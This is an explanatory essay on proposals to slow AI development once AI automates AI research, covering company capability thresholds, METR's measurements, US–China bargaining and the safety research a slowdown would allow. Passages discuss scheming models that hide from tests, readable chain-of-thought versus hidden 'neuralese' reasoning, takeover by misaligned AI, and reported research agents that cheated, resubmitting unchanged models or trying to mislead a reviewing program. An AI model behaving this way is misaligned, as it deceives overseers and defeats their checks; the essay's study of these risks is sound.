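The first estimate comes from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year, and so were the staff and chips that companies used for research. The second comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute.

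Progress sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths exceeds 1. In the paper's units, the first link is 1 and the second is 6.5, so the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

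At 9%, one extra point of capability eventually leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point more, and so on until the effect fades. The feedback makes progress faster but can't by itself keep it accelerating.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If the true gain were 1.5-fold, each point would add only about 2.5%, and the feedback would be about six times too weak to sustain itself, which is within Naam's range. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more than the one before, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

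Critics of a slowdown argue that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate mathematics problems and keep those whose answers can be verified, which gives developers plenty of training data, but that most jobs have no such supply. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow automated AI research, because AI would still need practice in the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that more general AI will require new ideas.

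This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive within months of automation. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an AI can also practise that on computers and easily check whether it has succeeded.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. But METR has since found, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute.

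METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI was adding about 70% to the company's earlier pace. This surprised even people who worry about an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Allowing for these doubts, METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing the details could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly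 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's findings are compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress at a company that keeps adding chips. But the findings weaken the case for waiting, because METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

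Progress can also be dangerously fast without running away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, but growth could still be faster than exponential. In an earlier survey reported in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of the 25 experts thought an intelligence explosion could follow once AI took over AI research, and 20 considered this a severe and urgent risk. The sample was small and "could" is a weak claim, but the result is enough to justify preparing.

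### Giving up a lead

President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Huang has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since a long one would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

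The argument about national power dates back to at least 1993, when the novelist Vernor Vinge, quoted by Noahpinion, wrote that the advantages of automation were so compelling that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. American opponents of a slowdown usually have China in mind. They fear that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could dominate other countries and make its control at home permanent. One critic quoted by thezvi complains that Plan A gives too little weight to the American view that authoritarianism is the real existential threat.

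The objection that a slowdown would weaken the United States' position against China is strongest when only American companies slow down. Amodei partly accepts it, which is why he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. A joint ceiling would remove the danger of falling behind as long as both countries kept to it, but the United States would still give up the chance to pull further ahead.

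The best reply to the concern that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown is that a lead protects a country only if its government can control the AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States stays ahead of China, and both countries lose control to their own systems. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy has little reason to accept this reply, but someone who puts the chance of losing control at even 10% has to weigh that risk against the chance that China would take the lead and misuse it.

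### A shared danger is not yet a bargain

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman accepts that the US and Chinese governments could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but denies that this gives them terms they could both accept. He argues that they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research, who sets the ceiling and who inspects sites with military links. Washington would be least willing to give the access that would attract China, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

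Friedman disputes that Chinese leaders will support Plan A once they understand superintelligence. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international body that exposes their research. If so, better evidence of danger wouldn't settle the disagreement.

He also thinks Plan A assumes each government has strengths that only the other has. China can build infrastructure and direct companies quickly, but independent auditors would struggle to work freely there. The United States has independent courts and experts, but its president shares power with Congress, the states and the courts, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Outside evaluators could tell an American agency what a company was doing, but the agency would still need legal power to stop it.

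Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have important parts of the chip industry and would also want something in return for cooperating. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada, where voters might object.

Friedman would start with smaller agreements, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Governments could add to these gradually and withdraw if they didn't work. The new US–China dialogue is a modest start of this kind. But a process that takes ten years to reach meaningful limits might reach them long after AI research is automated.

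Plan A's defenders reply that governments need a plan before a crisis makes them want one. Kokotajlo's co-author Romeo Dean expects people to be forced to confront superintelligence soon, and describes Plan A as a vision of how they could do that well. thezvi points out that the US government's response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would have sounded far-fetched a few months earlier.

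Researchers outside the AI Futures Project also support planning in advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by more than 20 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki, urges governments to prepare for several kinds of emergency. The researchers warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins.

A crisis could make governments willing to consider a deal they now reject, which answers the objection that nobody wants one today. Friedman's objection would remain, because two frightened governments could still disagree about who should end up stronger.

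### Power over a general technology

The last objection is that even a well-designed slowdown would concentrate power. AI is useful in almost every kind of work, so a government that decides how capable it may become has power over much of the economy and society. In a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", say defence against superintelligence means "concentrating power and exercising central control". They worry more about people using AI to exploit or oppress others, and think the best protection is to spread power and resources widely.

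Supporters of a slowdown reply that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could concentrate power even more than a slowdown would. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small technical lead could become an enormous advantage for one company or government, and that political elites might use a period of rapid change to capture institutions. Power may therefore become concentrated either way. People can at least challenge public rules, although a government can abuse emergency powers even in a real emergency.

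### If progress accelerated sharply

If automation allowed AI companies to make ten years' progress in one, Naam's argument would fail, because the feedback he considers too weak would be strong. Lee's doubt could remain reasonable for a while, since rapid progress on research tasks wouldn't prove that AI could overpower people.

One sceptic on Astral Codex Ten promises to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushes annual economic growth above 10% or puts more than 20% of workers out of a job, or if an AI escapes and secretly copies itself onto other computers. The economic signs might come too late, because AI could transform AI research well before it transformed the economy.

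Automated AI research would strengthen the argument that a slowdown gives up a national lead. If automation made research ten times faster, a company nine months ahead of its rival would make seven and a half years' progress, at the old rate, before the rival's own research sped up. Giving up such a lead would be a much greater loss than it would be today. But the company would also have only nine months to check systems that had changed that much.

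Friedman's objection would also still apply. Governments might be more eager to negotiate, but they would have less time to do so, and each extra month of lead would be worth more to the side that was ahead. The objection to state power might become more pressing, since frightened governments tend to seek more power.

In his November Noahpinion essay, Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the speed of progress would only postpone it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one.

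This is a serious problem for any plan that only slows the approach to the explosion. Plan A would instead stop at expert-level AI for about five years and use those systems for safety work, so the delay would come when research was fastest. Smith could still doubt that governments would maintain the pause. His objection applies more strongly to Amodei's extra year or two, whose value depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they have before the next ones arrive.

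## What would trigger the slowdown

Most of these proposals would begin the slowdown around when AI can do most AI research. But automation arrives gradually, so someone has to decide when there is enough to start the slowdown. In Plan A, a newly elected American president decides without a predefined measure. AI companies have instead tried to set the trigger in advance through conditional commitments, which are promises to slow down if a stated event occurs, often only if others do the same.

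### The five parts of a commitment

A company writing a conditional commitment must decide what event will count as the trigger, what it will do then, how the commitment depends on rivals, who will verify the facts, and when it may start again. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a commitment that covers all five. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

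| Part | Anthropic's commitment when it is in the lead |
|---|---|
| Measured event | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently |
| Promised action | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Condition on others | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Verifier | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
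| Release | The argument is strong enough, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

Suppose Anthropic trained such a model in March, with its nearest rival a year behind. It would have to hold back while its staff worked on the safety argument. If by September the rival seemed only two months from matching the model, Anthropic could proceed without finishing the argument. The promise therefore applies only while Anthropic has a large lead, much like OpenBrain's slowdown in *AI 2027*.

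Anthropic also commits that, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But neither commitment requires a delay when a close rival has poor safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but didn't name an event that would trigger a slowdown or pause. According to Scientific American, the leading companies would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

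OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would have developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

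### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic made a simpler promise in its 2023 policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If its safeguards fell behind, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The passage, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, didn't mention rivals.

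Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

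The new policy adds one check. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals would create similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic can still pause at any time, as it did when it delayed its next model in November.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reads the old policy as clearly unconditional and considers the change "massive". But an unconditional promise was hard to believe, because keeping it might have let a less careful company take the lead. The new promise does little in a close race, because if two companies made it and were level with each other, neither would have the clear lead that obliges it to stop.

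A promise to pause if every other leading developer also pauses would work better, because it could bind them all at once. Someone would have to establish that they had all reached the threshold, or agree that one company reaching it was enough. The wording also matters outside Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

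### How the companies define automated AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two tests. The substitution test is whether models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test is whether automation has led to "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.

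Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Making each researcher twice as productive wouldn't be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

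The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it does research better than human scientists, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar tests but gives no multiple for the acceleration.

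| Company | Full automation | Acceleration | Does the company promise to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the normal rate of progress | Only under the conditions about rivals |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | An AI research scientist better than any human | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | Yes, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
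| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | AI could replace any Google team working on better AI | Substantially faster than historical rates | No, but it requires stronger security and a safety case before release |

OpenAI has made the firmest promise and set the highest bar for acceleration. Its response to a different danger, hacking, suggests how it might apply that promise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its new model, Astra. It paused the internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. In September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release the model, with limits on who could use its full hacking abilities. A halt of this kind ends when OpenAI is satisfied with its own safeguards, which in this case took less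 than a month.

The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic (2026) admitted in early February that it was getting harder to be confident its models were below an older threshold, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It replaced that threshold later in the month, clarified the new one in April and revised it in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

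Anthropic's July revision clarified that AI doesn't count as accelerating progress if it only offsets the growing difficulty of research. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive, but the remaining ideas are three times as hard to find. Progress continues at its old rate, although it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend shows no sign of an explosion. That is reasonable if the danger is speed, but people could still lose track of how the company builds its models, and the threshold wouldn't be met until AI could replace the whole research staff.

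### Triggers proposed outside the companies

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose a threshold closer to this loss of oversight. A company crosses it when giving up AI agents would set back its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Clymer and colleagues want developers by then to understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and to be able to detect agents that use compute without permission.

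Another proposed threshold is the point where AI could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than a hundred times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before that point, developers should be reporting new dangers rapidly to their governments and able to protect their software against well-resourced attackers.

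These proposals came from a workshop with 20 participants, and several co-authors work at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities. This is some evidence that American and Chinese experts could agree on what to measure. But Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and don't recommend a pause at either.

Clymer and colleagues build on a statement made in Beijing in 2024, in which scientists from several countries called for a red line against any AI system improving itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance. They point out that nobody had settled what meaningful approval would involve. A manager who approves a thousand experiments a day without reading them might technically satisfy the rule.

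Most proposals for legislation don't rely on measuring automation. MIRI's draft treaty limits the number of operations in a training run. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI, whatever share of the research AI was doing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would begin when a company finishes training a much more capable model. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Inspectors could determine when training ended far more easily than they could calculate AI's share of the research, but they would still have to judge whether the model was much more capable. The law would also have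 to define the capability limits above which the authorities could block a model that lacked adequate safeguards.

### What anyone can measure now

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on automation, but the figures measure different things.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
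| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Achieved by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Speed of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It measures output, so it rises even if the extra code is unimportant. Anthropic's September index is more useful because it concerns research. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does most of the work under human supervision, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research happens without people.

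OpenAI defines a research intern as a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system could therefore qualify as an intern long before it could replace a research team.

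These results can all be right. Suppose writing code takes half of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the rest. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, a project that took 16 weeks now takes nine, with one week of coding and eight of waiting for experiments. The whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate is the closest to Anthropic's acceleration test. It is just below two, and its confidence interval spans the threshold. But Anthropic would compare the current rate with the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If that earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the multiple would fall to about 1.6. The substitution test is further from being met. Amodei said on 30 November that models couldn't yet build their successors without people but might be able to "in the near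 future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic may already be close to the threshold proposed by Clymer and colleagues, which compares the effect of losing AI with the effect of losing half the staff. METR guessed that AI had raised the company's pace of progress by about 70%, so giving it up would slow progress by about 41%. Losing half the staff would slow progress by 50% if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, but by only 29% if it grew with the square root of that number. In the second case, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. The comparison is rough because progress in models isn't the same as research productivity, but it shows how far apart two reasonable definitions of automated research can be.

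### Acting too early or too late

If the slowdown is triggered too early, companies lose time and money while researchers study models that may be too weak to teach them much. A false alarm would also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Trump already argues that strict rules could let China close the gap, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes. A halt over a danger that never appeared would help opponents of regulation make that case for years.

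If the trigger fires too late, AI may advance too far before governments can agree on a slowdown. Suppose two governments need 18 months to negotiate a deal. If they start when AI research is running at five times its former speed, and that speed holds, companies will make as much progress during the talks as they would have made in seven and a half years at the old speed.

OpenAI's acceleration test could be late for this reason. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that the test would allow about three years of progress before it took effect. If "several months" meant seven, OpenAI would make as much progress while waiting to confirm the acceleration as it would in 35 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI could act earlier if it decided that a model was already better than human research scientists, but it might prefer not to make that judgement.

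The critic would halt development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. If it doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, in the second half of 2027. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need much longer tasks before anyone could use this trigger.

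A better arrangement would have several triggers and reserve the most disruptive action for the strongest evidence. An alarm with an even chance of being false would be a good reason for two governments to start talking, but not to stop an industry for a year. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in February. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its old threshold. Because this was becoming harder to establish with confidence, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a far less disruptive step than a pause. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

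The trigger for preparation has to come first. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to put in place. Developers would have to start work on these practices by the end of 2026 if full automation arrives at the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median forecast.

### Who could check a company's own figure

A company has reasons to overstate or understate its figure for AI's contribution to its research. Before a share sale, it may want investors to believe that AI is transforming its research. If it is close to a threshold that would delay its next model, it may prefer a lower number. It can change the figure without lying by choosing the baseline, the tasks and the definition of "leading" a project.

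Outside checks are weakest on self-improvement, the risk that matters most for a slowdown. According to the critic of OpenAI's threshold, it was the only category of serious risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had tested. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's staff decide whether a model may advance to the next stage, and that an internal advisory group and a board committee may review their decisions.

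Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so a mistake in that decision could also prevent the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, even if Anthropic makes such a mistake. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a training run.

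Embedded evaluators can more easily question the figure itself. They could choose the sample of projects and rate Claude's contribution without relying on Claude. They could also ask a company to take away its AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and measure how much the work slows. METR has shown that outsiders can produce their own estimate from a company's data, although the company may still limit what they publish.

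When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British AI institutes tested models before public release but could not track models that companies used only for their own research. Clymer and colleagues suggest continuous testing of those models and interviews with technical staff. Amodei's proposed law would go further and require tests, run by state agencies or licensed outside testers.

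## What work would fill the slowdown

The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with it. One of Plan A's authors argues that five well-used years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten years spent at a low level of AI capability. In this view, the number of years matters less than safety effort (the amount of relevant safety research that people and AI systems complete) and the size of the safety tax developers can accept (how much they can give up to make AI safer).

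AI labour is important because solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. The type of AI that researchers study also matters. If the world had slowed down before today's kind of language model existed, researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned. Developers also need to be able to choose safer methods that are less efficient.

These factors can matter more than the length of the slowdown, as some invented figures show. If governments hold AI at a low level for ten years, the systems might double the speed of safety research, and perhaps a quarter of the results would still apply to the AI that eventually becomes dangerous. That would yield 10 × 2 × ¼, or 5 years' worth of useful research. If governments let AI rise quickly to near expert level and hold it there for five years, research might go 20 times as fast and half of it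 might still apply, which would yield 5 × 20 × ½, or 50 years' worth. But if expert-level AI made safety research only three times as fast, the five-year slowdown would yield 5 × 3 × ½, or 7.5 years' worth, not much more than the ten-year one.

A badly run slowdown could leave the world worse off by using up the political will for a pause, or a careful developer's lead, while chips accumulate for any later race. The author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

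### Paying for safer methods

The standard example of a safety tax concerns how models reason. Current models work through hard problems by writing out a chain of thought, and over a long stretch of reasoning almost nothing carries over except the written words. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares this to a person who writes a note, forgets everything, and later finds the note. A model carrying out a complicated plot would have to write much of it in its chain of thought, where people could read it.

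A model using hidden reasoning, which researchers call "neuralese", would pass its internal numbers forward instead of words. These numbers can hold far more information than text, so the model might need less compute to reach the same capability, but people couldn't read its reasoning.

Kokotajlo supposes, for illustration, that neuralese is five times as efficient. The United States and China could agree to ban it and let companies make up the difference with five times as much compute, which Plan A would provide through new data centres. If training compute tripled every year, giving up a fivefold saving would delay a company by about a year and a half. A company with a nine-month lead would then fall behind a rival that used neuralese. If both countries obeyed a ban, neither would fall behind the other.

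Readable reasoning is already useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used an AI monitor to read the reasoning of AI research agents. The monitor caught some agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, including one that had reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

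A ban on neuralese wouldn't by itself make models safe, since a model could still leave its real reasons out of what it writes. Kokotajlo would use some of the extra time to redesign training so that models rely more on their written reasoning.

He would also spend time cleaning up training data. Some practice tasks that companies use are impossible to solve in the intended way, so a model earns its reward only if it cheats. Companies try to find and fix these tasks, but this isn't their highest priority while they are racing each other.

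### A research programme for expert-level AI

In Plan A, the longest stretch of safety research comes during the hold at expert level, when developers would keep AI systems in secured and monitored facilities. Kokotajlo expects the systems to be misaligned at first, though in fairly ordinary ways. For example, a model might sometimes lie because its training rewarded lying.

Researchers would change a model's training, observe how its behaviour changed, and develop better ways to read its internal workings. Kokotajlo hopes that after a couple of years they could write a textbook explaining how a model learns the concept of honesty and which part of its training makes it act on that concept. The model might still fail in an untested situation or make a mistake when designing its successor. But he thinks it would be trustworthy enough to help look for something stronger, such as a new kind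 of AI whose good behaviour mathematicians could prove.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed programme by Greenblatt and Larsen, who call it a very rough draft. They wrote it for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, so Plan A would allow far more time for the same work. They would normally stop raising capability once AI could just about automate both AI research and safety research. Weaker systems would do less useful work, and stronger ones probably wouldn't speed things up much, because they would have to be held back until people understood the results.

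Because schemers try to hide from tests, researchers would work partly with deliberately misaligned models and other substitutes.

| What researchers would study | How they would obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model that schemes after ordinary training | Catch one during development | It tries to avoid being caught |
| A model that schemes after artificial training | Design a training process likely to produce scheming | Ordinary training might produce a different kind of schemer |
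| A model that imitates a schemer | Train or instruct it to act like one | Results may not transfer to real schemers at all |
| A model with one trait in common with schemers | For example, use a model that expresses conservative views only to users it believes are conservative | It resembles a schemer in only one respect |

If researchers could rule out scheming, they could learn much more from ordinary tests of behaviour. The tests would have to cover open-ended research as well as honesty and obedience. Researchers could set a model a problem with no published solution, or remove an idea from its knowledge and see whether it rediscovers the idea. They would train the model on some tests and hold back others to check whether its good behaviour carried over.

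Developers would combine these results in a safety case for each new model, and eventually in the case for a handoff to AIs. The handoff described in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* would cover strategy and other risks as well as AI development. The first AIs to take over would need to be aligned, wise and competent enough to improve these qualities in their successors. If they fell short, each generation might pass its shortcomings on to the next.

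Greenblatt and Larsen expect that real companies would probably never make this decision deliberately. Instead, companies would raise capability too quickly, insist on keeping people in charge, and lose control in practice as those people fell behind. They think that with so short a lead, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company followed the roadmap. Plan A's longer hold would also leave time to look for alternatives such as human enhancement.

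### Forecasts, institutions and values

Governments would also need time to prepare society for more powerful AI. Kokotajlo wants voters to have honest AI advisers that are good at forecasting, which would help voters resist propaganda and notice when they were losing power. *Introducing Plan A* describes a future in which politicians and journalists use such forecasts to compare policies before choosing one.

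An AI adviser that people trust could also manipulate them. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China could agree not to train AI to be very good at persuasion, or to make it refuse to help with political advertisements.

He thinks AI could make some institutions less intrusive too. A government could send an auditing program to a person's data to find out whether they were a terrorist. The program would answer that one question and then delete itself. The government would then need to collect less data, though much would still depend on who chose the questions.

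AI could help people find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do. Kokotajlo thinks defence against biological attack is more urgent because attackers with biological weapons may have an advantage over defenders, while most misuse by small groups is manageable.

People would also have to decide what values a trusted AI should have. It could follow its government's orders, follow the general will of humanity, or look for moral truths by itself. Alexander expects countries to settle on different answers or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the resulting AI systems to bargain with each other over any conflicts. The systems would need to be good at philosophy, which they may not be by default. In the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, a member of the scenario's team calls this a big concern and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

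AI labour is a poor substitute for time in this kind of work. Kokotajlo expects society to change much more slowly than AI systems can think, because people would still think at their usual speed. Even with excellent advisers, voters can't fit fifty years of argument about values into five, but a ten-year slowdown would give them ten years to argue.

### One author's odds

The Plan A author who puts safety effort ahead of time has estimated the chance of a "great future" in three cases.

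| Case | Assumptions | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run slowdown | Ten years that follow the path in *AI 2040* | 95% |
| Crude slowdown | Ten years under harsh limits on compute, with no exception for safety research because regulators can't tell it from capability research | 50% |
| No slowdown | The same background assumptions, but companies race | 20% |

These figures are one person's judgements, with a benefit of 30 percentage points from any ten-year slowdown and another 45 from running it well. They restate the argument in numbers and aren't separate evidence for it. The 95% figure also assumes that events go roughly as they do in the story. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at 15%.

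A government that attempts the well-run version might fail. If failure left only a 15% chance of a great future, slightly worse than no slowdown, the attempt would need about a 44% chance of success to beat the crude slowdown. If failure merely led to the crude version, the attempt would always be worth making. So the choice depends on how bad failure could be, which the author's three figures don't cover.

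### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much safety research AI could already do. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Chen and colleagues chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to try to fix it in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

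The score combined three to five public tests. It measured how much of the gap the agent had closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result, and it was zero unless the model improved on every test. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they fell far short of eliminating the failures. In extra runs on flattery, the full system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

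Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

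A smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, is closer to what a slowdown would require. After 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

The monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. A future AI that tried harder to avoid detection might be more successful.

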